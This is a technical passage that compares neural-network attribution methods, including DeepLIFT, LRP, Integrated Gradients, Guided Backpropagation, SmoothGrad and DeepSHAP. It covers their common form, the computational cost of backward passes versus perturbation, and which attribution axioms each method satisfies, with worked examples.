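Suppose a network alternates weighted sums with nonlinear functions $f$. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to an input is a sum over all paths that connect the two. Each path contributes the product of its weights and of the slopes $f'(z)$ of the units it passes through. Ancona and colleagues replace the slope with a general factor $g$:

$$\frac{\partial^g S_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p \in P_{ic}} \Bigl(\prod w_p \prod g(z)_p\Bigr)$$

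Here $P_{ic}$ is the set of paths from input $i$ to output $c$. To get a score, they multiply this modified derivative by the input or by its difference from the baseline. With $z^0$ for a unit's input at the baseline, three methods take this form:

| Method | Multiplies by | Factor $g$ | On the graph of $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | $x_i$ | $f'(z)$ | slope of the curve at $z$ |
| LRP, epsilon rule | $x_i$ | $f(z)/z$ | slope of the line from the origin to the point at $z$ |
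| DeepLIFT, Rescale | $x_i - x_i^0$ | $\dfrac{f(z) - f(z^0)}{z - z^0}$ | slope of the line from the baseline point to the point at $z$ |

The proof for DeepLIFT is short. DeepLIFT's multipliers obey the ordinary chain rule, the Linear rule uses the weights, and the Rescale rule uses this ratio.

LRP takes one more step. Suppose that the relevance of each unit $j$ in some layer is its activation times its modified derivative, $R_j = x_j D_j$. This holds at the output, where $D = 1$. Neglecting $\epsilon$, the rule gives the layer below

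$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j}\, x_j D_j = x_i \sum_j w_{ji}\, \frac{f(z_j)}{z_j}\, D_j$$

because $x_j = f(z_j)$. The last sum is the modified derivative for unit $i$ with $g = f(z)/z$, so the relevance has the same form one layer further down, and the argument repeats until it reaches the input.

Integrated Gradients uses the true slope at each unit, sums the products of these slopes over all paths through the network, and averages that sum along the straight line from the baseline to the input. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule does not fit the table because it uses two factors per unit, one for the positive part of the change in the unit's input and one for the negative part.

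### Where the scores coincide

For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ equals the slope, which is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the epsilon rule therefore gives the same scores as gradient times input, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. Shrikumar and colleagues had already derived this in 2016 by showing that each hidden unit's activation cancels between one layer and the next.

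LRP with this rule therefore fails on the threshold network and on the saturated network $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$, just as gradient times input does.

Sarpong and Commey list the absence of biases as a condition for the equivalence. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the threshold network has a bias and both methods still give 11. The bias only has to be included in the rule's denominator. If the rule divided by $\sum_i w_{ji} x_i$ alone, the input would score $11/11 \times 1 = 1$ and the two methods would differ.

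DeepLIFT and the epsilon rule also coincide when the baseline is all zeros, the network has no biases, and every nonlinear function satisfies $f(0) = 0$. Every unit in the network is then zero at the baseline, so DeepLIFT's factor becomes $(f(z) - 0)/(z - 0)$, which is the same as LRP's. ReLU and tanh meet the condition on $f$, but the sigmoid does not. Koenen and Wright give this result without the condition on biases, but that condition is necessary. In the threshold network at $x = 11$, for example, DeepLIFT gives 1 and LRP gives 11.

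In a ReLU network without biases, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same attributions as gradient times input and DeepLIFT with Rescale. Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every unit by the same number, so no unit switches on or off. The gradient is therefore constant on the line from zero to the input, and its average equals the gradient at the input. This is why all three methods gave attributions of 0 and 2 for the minimum of 3 and 2. Most trained networks do have biases, and Shrikumar and colleagues attributed DeepLIFT's better results in 2016 to them.

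LRP's factor $f(z)/z$ becomes very large near $z = 0$ if $f(0)$ is not zero. At $z = 0.01$ a sigmoid returns about 0.5025, so the factor is about 50, while the sigmoid's slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues trained some digit classifiers with sigmoid units and others with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. In both cases, LRP's epsilon rule concentrated its scores on a few pixels, and they suspect that dividing by small values of $z$ is the reason. DeepLIFT avoids the problem because its numerator shrinks along with its denominator.

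None of this applies to LRP as a whole, which has many other rules. Some of them amplify positive contributions, and users often apply different rules to different layers. Many modified backward passes also fail tests that randomise the network's weights, and *When Explanations Lie* (2019) sets out to explain why.

### DeepLIFT as Integrated Gradients in one step

DeepLIFT's factor is itself an average slope:

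$$\frac{f(z) - f(z^0)}{z - z^0} = \frac{1}{z - z^0} \int_{z^0}^{z} f'(t)\, dt$$

DeepLIFT averages each unit's slope before multiplying the averages along each path, whereas Integrated Gradients multiplies the slopes at each point on the straight line from the baseline to the input and then averages the products.

The two methods agree exactly, however far the input is from the baseline, if the network has only one layer of nonlinear units followed by a weighted sum. Each unit's input then moves steadily from $z^0$ to $z$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, and each path through the network contains at most one slope to average, so the order of averaging and multiplying doesn't matter. With more nonlinear layers, the methods generally differ because averaging the product of several slopes usually gives a different result from multiplying their averages.

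A network from the appendix of Sundararajan and colleagues makes the gap visible:

$$y = \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

Let the baseline be $(0, 0)$ and the input $(3, 1)$, so that the output rises from 0 to 1. For DeepLIFT, the changes are:

| Unit | Change in input | Change in output | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ | from −1 to 2 | from 0 to 2 | 2/3 |
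| $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ | from 0 to 1 | from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Outer ReLU | from 0 to 1 | from 0 to 1 | 1 |

The scores are $3 \times 2/3 = 2$ for $x_1$ and $1 \times (-1) = -1$ for $x_2$.

Integrated Gradients follows the points $(3\alpha, \alpha)$. Along this line, the input of the outer ReLU falls to −1/3, climbs back to zero at $\alpha = ½$ and then rises to 1. The outer ReLU is therefore off for the first half of the line, where both derivatives are zero. On the second half they are 1 and −1, so the scores are $3 \times ½ = 1.5$ and $1 \times (-½) = -0.5$. Each method's scores add up to 1, but DeepLIFT uses only the values at the two ends of the line, so its scores don't reflect the dip between them.

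In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey state conditions under which the two methods agree. The network may contain only linear layers and monotonic nonlinear functions that act on one unit at a time, such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. It may not contain skip connections, concatenations or attention layers, and the methods must use a single fixed baseline. Even then, they claim agreement only in the limit as the input approaches the baseline.

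The last condition, that the input be close to the baseline, matters most. The network above meets all the conditions on its design, but the two methods give it different scores because $(3, 1)$ is not close to $(0, 0)$. Very near the baseline, the methods agree easily because both reduce to the gradient times a small difference wherever the network is smooth, but a photograph is far from a black baseline image. The ban on skip connections is stricter than the mathematics requires. In the minimum network $i_1 - \text{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$, the first input also reaches the output directly, skipping the ReLU, yet the methods agree exactly.

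Sarpong and Commey credit the result to Ancona and colleagues, whose evidence for it is experimental. Ancona and colleagues took a thousand inputs from each of several datasets, set random groups of features to zero, and correlated each group's total score with the change in output. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients behaved very similarly on handwritten digits and photographs, especially in simple models. They behaved differently in a recurrent network for film reviews, whose gates multiply units together. A sum over a random group of pixels can hide differences between individual pixels, so the experiment is better evidence that the methods perform alike than that their maps match.

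DeepLIFT is still often introduced as an approximation of Integrated Gradients. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which explains vision models through concepts, presents it as a single-point estimate that avoids the compute-intensive integral. But DeepLIFT isn't necessarily wrong where the two methods differ. It never runs the network on the unfamiliar inputs that lie on the line between the reference and the actual input. Prakash and colleagues suspected that these inputs harmed Integrated Gradients in their DNA tests.

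### Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad

Guided Backpropagation also changes what happens at a ReLU, but in a way that the common form does not cover. Let $R$ be the signal that reaches a ReLU on the backward pass and $z$ the ReLU's input on the forward pass. An ordinary backward pass lets $R$ through if $z$ is positive. The deconvolutional network, an earlier method of Zeiler and Fergus, lets $R$ through if $R$ itself is positive. Guided Backpropagation requires both:

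$$R_{\text{below}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The factor therefore depends on the signal from above as well as on the unit's own activation.

In the two-layer network at $(3, 1)$, the signal reaching $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ is −1, so the method discards it and $x_2$ scores zero. But $x_2$ does affect the output, which would be 2 instead of 1 without it. Sundararajan and colleagues show that in an equivalent network $x_2$ scores zero for every input. The method also fails on the saturated network, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out, because the signal reaching its ReLU is negative and the ReLU is also off.

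SmoothGrad leaves the backward pass alone and averages its results over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\text{SG}_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each $\varepsilon_k$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Koenen and Wright's R package uses 50 noisy copies of the input by default, with $\sigma$ set to a tenth of the input's range. SmoothGrad averages gradients in a neighbourhood of the input and has no baseline, whereas Integrated Gradients averages them along a path between the input and a baseline. SmoothGrad is still a local attribution and does little to correct for saturation. For $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$ with $\sigma = 0.2$, a copy has a non-zero slope only if the noise pushes it below 1, which happens less than once in a million draws.

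Sarpong and Commey show that SmoothGrad's average estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at $x$ is the original model's average output over noisy copies of $x$. This does not hold for some implementations, which take absolute values before averaging. *SmoothGrad* (2017) also applies the noise to Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, and reports that the maps become more visually coherent. This is evidence that the maps are more plausible, but smoother maps are not necessarily more faithful.

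### DeepSHAP

A single baseline can be hard to justify, so Lundberg and Lee's DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT over many of them, usually examples from the training data. With $M$ baselines $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(M)}$, the score is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} \bigl(x_i - x_i^{(k)}\bigr)\, m_i^{(k)}$$

where $m_i^{(k)}$ is DeepLIFT's multiplier from input $i$ to the output for baseline $k$. The scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. In an example from Koenen and Wright, a network predicts 2,994 bicycle rentals on a day of about 8 °C. Measured against a sample of 100 days from the dataset, the DeepSHAP scores for temperature, humidity and the other features add up to −1,416, because the prediction is that far below the average for those days.

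DeepSHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, and the approximation rests on two assumptions, one of which concerns absent features. DeepSHAP fills these in from the baselines without regard to the features that are present, so it can give a cold winter day the humidity of a humid summer one. *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (2022) instead describes the target as the Shapley values of a conditional expectation, which averages only over data that match the features present. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only if the features are statistically independent.

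The other assumption is that each unit responds roughly linearly to its inputs between the baseline and the input. If the response is exactly linear over that range, Rescale's proportional division matches the Shapley values, but otherwise the two can differ. For example, computing the minimum of 3 and 2 needs only one ReLU, but Rescale gives 0 and 2 where the Shapley values are 1 and 1. This contradicts Sarpong and Commey's description of DeepSHAP as exact for linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline. Using more baselines averages such errors but doesn't guarantee that they cancel.

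## Why is one backward pass so much cheaper than perturbing the input?

A perturbation method reruns the network for every feature it tests, so the computation it needs grows with the number of features. A backward pass finds the derivatives for all features with only as much computation as a few forward passes, however many features there are. This is possible because different inputs reach the output through many of the same units, and the backward pass computes each unit's effect on the output only once.

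### Going back through the computation

The saving is easy to see in a function that multiplies its inputs, an example that Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues use in *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work. To compute $f = x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4$ at the point $(2, 3, 4, 5)$, a program multiplies from left to right and keeps the intermediate results: $a = x_1 x_2 = 6$, then $b = a x_3 = 24$, then $f = b x_4 = 120$. To get the derivatives, it works through the same three multiplications in reverse. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so every step uses numbers the program already has.

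| Step, in reverse order | Derivative of $f$ for the left factor | Derivative of $f$ for the right factor |
|---|---|---|
| $f = b \cdot x_4$ | for $b$: $x_4 = 5$ | for $x_4$: $b = 24$ |
| $b = a \cdot x_3$ | for $a$: $5 \times x_3 = 20$ | for $x_3$: $5 \times a = 30$ |
| $a = x_1 \cdot x_2$ | for $x_1$: $20 \times x_2 = 60$ | for $x_2$: $20 \times x_1 = 40$ |

The derivatives for $x_1$ and $x_2$ both use the value of 20 computed for $a$. With 1,000 inputs, the forward pass takes 999 multiplications and the backward pass at most 1,998. Changing one input at a time and recomputing the product takes about a million.

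The same procedure works for any program built from simple operations. Write $v_j$ for an intermediate result and $\bar v_j$ for the derivative of the output with respect to it. Then

$$\bar v_j = \sum_{i \,:\, v_i \text{ uses } v_j} \bar v_i \, \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial v_j}$$

Each term in these sums belongs to one link between an operation and one of its arguments. The program processes each link once, computing a simple local derivative and doing one multiplication and one addition. Basic operations have one or two arguments, so there are at most twice as many links as operations.

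A backward pass uses reverse-mode differentiation, which carries derivatives from the output back to the inputs. Forward-mode differentiation starts from the inputs instead, and each pass covers only one of them. For a function with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the computation at a small constant times $n$ evaluations of the function in forward mode, and the same constant times $m$ evaluations in reverse mode. A classifier has many inputs and an explanation usually concerns one output, so reverse mode takes much less computation.

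DeepLIFT's multipliers follow the same chain rule, so it saves computation in the same way. Computing the Rescale rule's ratio takes two subtractions and a division per unit. RevealCancel needs more operations per unit, but their number is also fixed.

### The exact bound

Baur and Strassen (1983), in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, proved the classical bound. It concerns rational functions, which need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Let $L$ be the smallest number of multiplications and divisions that suffices for a computation, where additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants are free. Then

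$$L\!\left(f, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n}\right) \le 3\,L(f)$$

The left side covers the function and all its derivatives together, and the number of inputs doesn't appear on the right. The product of 1,000 numbers fits the bound, since it takes 999 multiplications forward and 1,998 back, three times as many as the product alone.

If we count every operation, computing a function and all its derivatives takes at most 4 times as many operations as computing the function alone. Suppose a program computes the function with $A$ additions and subtractions, $S$ multiplications by constants, and $M$ other multiplications and divisions. Baur and Strassen show that $2A + M$ operations of the first type, $2S$ of the second and $3M$ of the third are enough for the function and all its derivatives. The total is $2A + 2S + 4M$, which is at most $4(A + S + M)$.

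A backward pass also takes less work in attribution than in training, as these separate counts show. Nearly all the work in a typical network goes into weighted sums, which need about as many additions as multiplications. In attribution the weights are constants, so the multiplications count towards $S$. Both $A$ and $S$ double, so the backward pass adds about as much work as one forward pass. Training also needs derivatives for the weights, so the weights become variables and the multiplications count towards $M$. The total is then about $6M$ operations, compared with $2M$ for the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about twice the work of a forward pass.

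A ReLU is not a rational function, so the 1983 theorem doesn't strictly cover most networks. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (Bolte, Boustany and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to programs that combine arithmetic with ReLUs, exponentials and logarithms. If every operation takes one unit of computation, the forward and backward passes together take at most five times as much as the forward pass alone. The factor of five comes from additions and multiplications. Each takes one unit in the forward pass, then one multiplication and one addition for each of its two arguments in the backward pass. For a ReLU, the factor is 3.

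Other sources give different constants. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* cites a standard textbook by Griewank and Walther for a constant below 6 and typically between 2 and 3, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states the Baur–Strassen theorem for polynomials with a factor of 5. These numbers are hard to compare because they depend on which operations are counted and how they are weighted. Gasnikov and colleagues point out that the 3 in the original theorem excludes additions. In every version, the constant does not depend on the number of inputs.

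Estimating the gradient by perturbation means changing each of the $n$ inputs in turn. This takes $n + 1$ evaluations of the function, so the work grows with the number of inputs. The result is only an approximation, because large changes introduce error from the function's curvature and tiny ones lose precision to rounding.

### The price in memory

In the product example, the derivative for $x_3$ needed the intermediate result $a = 6$. A backward pass may need any result of the forward pass, so the program has to store them all. Gasnikov and colleagues note that the memory required grows in proportion to the number of operations, and they call this the bottleneck in training large networks. Occlusion avoids this problem because it uses only forward passes, which can discard a layer's activations once no later layer needs them.

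In principle, attribution can use less memory than training. The multipliers of a weighted sum are its weights, so the program doesn't need to store the sum's inputs when the weights are constants. The slope of a ReLU depends only on whether the unit was active, which takes one bit to store. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule has to store a ratio for each unit instead. Where a network multiplies two activations, the program still needs both values.

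Another way to save memory is to throw activations away and compute them again when the backward pass reaches them. Programmers call this checkpointing. Suppose a network is a chain of 1,024 layers of equal size and cost:

| What the program keeps | Layers in memory at once | Extra forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer | 1,024 | 0 |
| Every 32nd layer, plus the 32 it is working on | about 64 | about 1 |
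| Midpoints, by repeated halving | about 11 | about 5 |
| Only the input | 1 or 2 | about 512 |

In the last row, the program starts again from the input for every layer, so the recomputation grows with the square of the depth. Keeping every 32nd layer requires far less recomputation, because the program recomputes each stretch of 32 layers only once, just before it goes back through that stretch. *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (2016) brought checkpointing to deep networks in general and showed that training memory can grow more slowly than the network.

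Repeated halving reduces memory use further. The program stores the activations at the middle of the chain, processes the second half and then the first, and splits each half in the same way. *Divide-and-Conquer Checkpointing for Arbitrary Programs with No User Annotation* (2017) describes software that does this automatically for any program. Both the memory and the repeated work can then grow only logarithmically with the program's length.

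### Passes per explanation

The table below compares the number of passes each method needs to explain one output. The last column gives the total computation for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, treating each pixel's three colour values as one feature and counting a backward pass as two forward passes. That ratio is the figure for training, so it somewhat overstates the computation that gradient-based methods need.

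| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost for the photograph, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT, one baseline | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT, $M$ baselines | $M + 1$ | $M$ | 301 for 100 baselines |
| Integrated Gradients, $m$ steps | $m$ | $m$ | 150 for 50 steps |
| Occlusion, $n$ features | $n + 1$ | 0 | 50,177 by pixel, 197 by patch |
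| Sampled Shapley values, $K$ orders | about $Kn$ | 0 | for 100 orders, about 5 million by pixel, 19,600 by patch |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | 0 | about $10^{59}$ by patch |

The photograph has $224 \times 224 = 50{,}176$ pixels. Occlusion needs one pass per pixel and one for the unaltered picture, so by this count it takes over 12,000 times as much computation as DeepLIFT. Occluding patches of 16 by 16 pixels instead leaves a 14 by 14 grid of 196 features, which needs 197 passes.

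DeepLIFT needs a forward pass and a modified backward pass for each baseline, so DeepSHAP with 100 baselines takes about as much compute as Integrated Gradients with 100 steps. The 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues give for Integrated Gradients take as much compute as 60 to 900 forward passes.

They also give computing time as a reason against using Shapley values for deep networks. Even for a small image of 100 by 100 pixels, adding the pixels one by one in a single order takes 10,000 calls to the network, and there are $10{,}000!$ orders. Many orders pass through the same sets of features, so the exact calculation needs only one run of the network for each set, which gives the $2^n$ in the table. Ten features have over 3.6 million orders but need only 1,024 runs. For 196 patches, though, $2^n$ runs are still infeasible.

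Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* is consistent with these counts. Its column for passes lists the number of examples for DeepLIFT, the number of steps times the number of examples for Integrated Gradients, and the number of examples times the number of features for occlusion. DeepLIFT's entry includes a factor for the number of features only in the memory column, because any method that scores every feature has to store a number for each one, and the input itself takes up space in proportion to its features. The entry for DeepSHAP's passes mentions steps, but the method has none, so this should presumably be the number of baselines.

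The memory column also has a factor for the number of steps in Integrated Gradients, because a program can run all the points between the baseline and the input in one batch. This is faster but takes more memory. Occlusion offers the same choice, and Captum's memory entry for it includes the number of altered inputs in each evaluation.

### Where the advantage shrinks

The advantage of a backward pass depends on the number of features. With three features, occlusion needs four forward passes, which is as much compute as DeepLIFT needs. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes as much compute as occlusion with 149 features. For the photograph, it therefore takes only slightly less compute than occlusion with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and three times as much as occlusion with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, which needs just 50 passes. For a table of ten medical measurements, even exact Shapley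 values are practical, because 1,024 runs of a small network take very little time.

Grouping features also changes what the scores mean. Under occlusion, a patch's score is the effect of removing all its pixels together, which can differ from the sum of those pixels' DeepLIFT scores. If the user cares about whole objects or words, the grouped occlusion score may be more useful, and it is then no longer clear that a method that needs less computation is worth its approximations.

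Perturbing the input can take less compute than backward passes when there are many outputs to explain. One forward pass on an altered image returns the logits of all classes, so 197 passes are enough to score every patch for every class. A backward pass starts from one output, so explaining each of 1,000 logits separately takes one forward and 1,000 backward passes, or the equivalent of 2,001 forward passes by the count above. DeepLIFT's correction for the softmax subtracts the mean contribution over all classes. Because the scores add up across outputs, this takes only one backward pass, starting from the logit minus the mean of all logits.

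A perturbation method can also avoid repeating computations that the change doesn't affect. Genomics researchers often use in-silico mutagenesis, which replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with each of the other three letters. A sequence of 200 letters needs 601 forward passes, including one for the original. But if each filter in the first convolutional layer covers 15 letters, changing one letter affects no more than 15 of the layer's 186 output positions, and a program can copy the rest from the original run. The affected stretch widens in each later convolutional layer, so copying saves the most computation in the early ones.

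Sometimes a backward pass is not available. The theorems assume a program whose individual operations are known and have derivatives that take little compute. Gasnikov and colleagues give a physical measurement and a call to someone else's simulation software as counterexamples, and the same applies to a model that users can reach only through a company's website. Perturbation still works in these cases because it needs only inputs and outputs.

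### Running times and networks without biases

The number of passes only roughly indicates how long an explanation takes. A perturbation method can process its altered inputs in parallel because they don't depend on each other, whereas a backward pass can't start until its forward pass has finished. Memory use also affects the time, because a method that fills a graphics processor's memory has to work in smaller batches.

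In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) measured a case in which the difference in running time was much larger than the difference in the number of gradients. They studied training with attribution priors, which penalise a network if its attribution scores have some unwanted property, such as showing that it relies on a feature the developer wants it to ignore. The scores must be computed at every training step, so the extra time for each explanation adds up over the whole of training. They compared a method that needs one gradient with Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that samples its baselines at random. With 32 samples, Expected Gradients needs about 32 times as many gradients, but training the image network ResNet-50 with it on one graphics processor took about 130 times as long, which would turn days into months.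 This factor doesn't carry over to explaining a finished model, because training with attribution priors also requires differentiating the attribution scores themselves.

Their faster method is gradient times input on ReLU networks without biases, where it equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. Hesse and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose that multiplying the input by any positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^k$, for some $k \ge 1$. The gradient at $\alpha x$ is then $\alpha^{k-1}$ times the gradient at $x$, and averaging over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives

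$$\text{IG}_i = \frac{1}{k}\, x_i\, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

For the product $x_1 x_2$, doubling both inputs multiplies the output by four, so $k = 2$. At $(1, 1)$, gradient times input gives each input a score of 1, and dividing by $k$ gives the ½ that Integrated Gradients assigns. In a network of weighted sums, ReLUs and max or average pooling, removing all the biases makes $k = 1$.

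Hesse and colleagues trained three well-known image networks on ImageNet with and without bias terms. They measured how often the correct label was among the network's top five predictions, and the average difference between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, relative to the size of the scores.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases | Gap to Integrated Gradients with biases | Gap without biases |
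|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Without biases, the gaps between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are small errors in the numerical integration. With biases, the two methods gave very different scores, so gradient times input could not replace Integrated Gradients on those networks. Integrated Gradients took about 128 steps to settle, or 384 forward passes by the count above, compared with 3 for the single gradient.

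Removing the biases reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Hesse and colleagues had expected a larger loss, because earlier work had described biases as important for accuracy, and they recommend testing the effect on each new network before relying on it. Developers also have to train the network without biases from the start, since deleting them from a finished network would change the model they want to explain. They can't choose the baseline either, because the shortcut works only when the baseline is all zeros, so a feature with the value zero always scores zero.

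In a test on medical survey data with only 100 people in each training set, these restrictions did little harm. Training with the single gradient gave better predictions than training with Expected Gradients until the latter used about 32 samples, after which Expected Gradients was slightly better. The shortcut also requires layers that scale in a particular way, which sigmoids and standard attention layers don't. Removing the biases from a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is therefore not enough to make one gradient equal Integrated Gradients.

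## Which formal guarantees do these methods keep, and which do they break?

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a strange model, so they judged methods by axioms, which are properties that any good method should have. Several of the axioms come from economics, where they govern how to divide the cost of a shared project among people who demand different amounts of it. In attribution, the features correspond to the people and the network's output to the cost. Integrated Gradients satisfies all six axioms below, and DeepLIFT satisfies three.

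### The axioms and the reasons for them

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output from baseline to input. This gives the scores the same unit as the output, so a score of 2 means that the feature accounts for 2 points of the change in the logit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, for example to set an insurance premium, and not only to pick the top label. But completeness constrains only the total, so it doesn't guarantee that the scores show how the output would change if a feature changed.

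There are two sensitivity axioms. Sensitivity (a) applies when an input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the function gives them different outputs. That feature must then get a non-zero score, because nothing else could have caused the change. Sensitivity (b), which economists call the dummy axiom, requires a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on.

Linearity requires that if a network outputs $aF + bG$, a weighted sum of networks $F$ and $G$, its scores equal $a$ times the scores for $F$ plus $b$ times the scores for $G$. For instance, when a forecaster averages the outputs of two models, each feature's score for the average should be the average of its scores under the two models.

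Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the model's output. The symmetry axiom requires them to get the same score when they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline. For example, if a model computes the sigmoid of $x_1 + x_2$, with both inputs at 1 and both baseline values at 0, then $x_1$ and $x_2$ must get equal scores.

Implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give the same scores for two networks that return the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution means assigning blame for an output to the input features, a definition that doesn't mention how the network computes the output.

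### From completeness to sensitivity (a)

Suppose only feature $i$ differs from the baseline and the output changes. By completeness, the scores add up to that change. If every unchanged feature scores zero, $R_i$ must equal the whole change, so it is nonzero.

Sundararajan and colleagues left out the condition on unchanged features. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the conclusion does not hold without it. For example, a method that always attributes the entire change in output to the first feature is complete, but it gives the second feature nothing when only the second has changed. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT meet the condition because both multiply by $x_i - x_i^0$.

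The plain gradient breaks sensitivity (a) on the saturating network $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where the derivative at 2 is zero although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline of 0. Occlusion satisfies sensitivity (a) but not completeness. If only one feature differs from the baseline, its occlusion score equals the change in output, but if several differ and interact, their scores may not add up to the total change.

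### Which methods satisfy which axioms

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity (a) | Sensitivity (b) | Linearity | Symmetry | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient × input | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| DeepLIFT | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
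| Occlusion, one feature at a time | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley value | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In a ReLU network, LRP's epsilon rule gives the same attributions as gradient times input, so it keeps and breaks the same guarantees. DeepLIFT needs a suitable rule for every operation to satisfy completeness, and completeness can fail in networks that multiply units together.

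A small network is enough to show most of Guided Backpropagation's failures:

$$y = -\text{ReLU}(x_1) - x_2 - \text{ReLU}(-x_2)$$

The last two terms together equal $-\text{ReLU}(x_2)$, so the function treats both inputs alike. At $(1, 1)$, Guided Backpropagation discards the negative signal before it reaches $x_1$, so $x_1$ gets 0, while $x_2$ gets −1 through its direct connection. This breaks symmetry. It also breaks implementation invariance, because the two forms of the same one-input function give that input different scores. Linearity fails because $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ gives $x_1$ a score of 1 but $-\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ gives it 0. For the same reason, $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$, which is always zero, gives $x$ a score of 1 and breaks sensitivity (b).

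The entries for methods that use true gradients hold only where the derivatives exist. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. The two inputs are equal all along the straight line between these points, and the maximum has no derivative there, so Integrated Gradients is undefined. Software still returns numbers because it usually treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as 0. If the code computes the maximum as $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the scores are 0 and 1, and if it computes $x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, they are 1 and 0. In this case, even Integrated Gradients breaks symmetry and implementation invariance in practice.

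### Two networks, one function

To show that DeepLIFT breaks implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues compare the network on which DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients disagreed earlier, here called $g$, with a second network $f$:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

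$f$ and $g$ are the same function. If $x_1$ is at least 1, then $\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ both equal $x_1 - 1$. If $x_1$ is below 1, the input to the outer ReLU is negative in $f$ and at most zero in $g$, so both return 0.

Let the baseline be $(0, 0)$ and the input $(3, 1)$, so that both outputs rise from 0 to 1. In $f$, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule finds these changes:

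| Unit in $f$ | Change in input | Change in output | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ | from 0 to 3 | from 0 to 3 | 1 |
| $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ | from 0 to 1 | from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Outer ReLU | from −1 to 1 | from 0 to 1 | ½ |

The scores are $3 \times 1 \times ½ = 1.5$ for $x_1$ and $1 \times 1 \times (-1) \times ½ = -0.5$ for $x_2$. The scores for $g$, worked out earlier, are 2 and −1.

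Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along the line $(3\alpha, \alpha)$ from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$. In $f$, the input to the outer ReLU is $3\alpha - 1 - \alpha = 2\alpha - 1$, which is positive when $\alpha > \frac{1}{2}$. The derivatives there are 1 and −1, so the scores are $3 \times \frac{1}{2} = 1.5$ and $1 \times (-\frac{1}{2}) = -0.5$, the same as for $g$.

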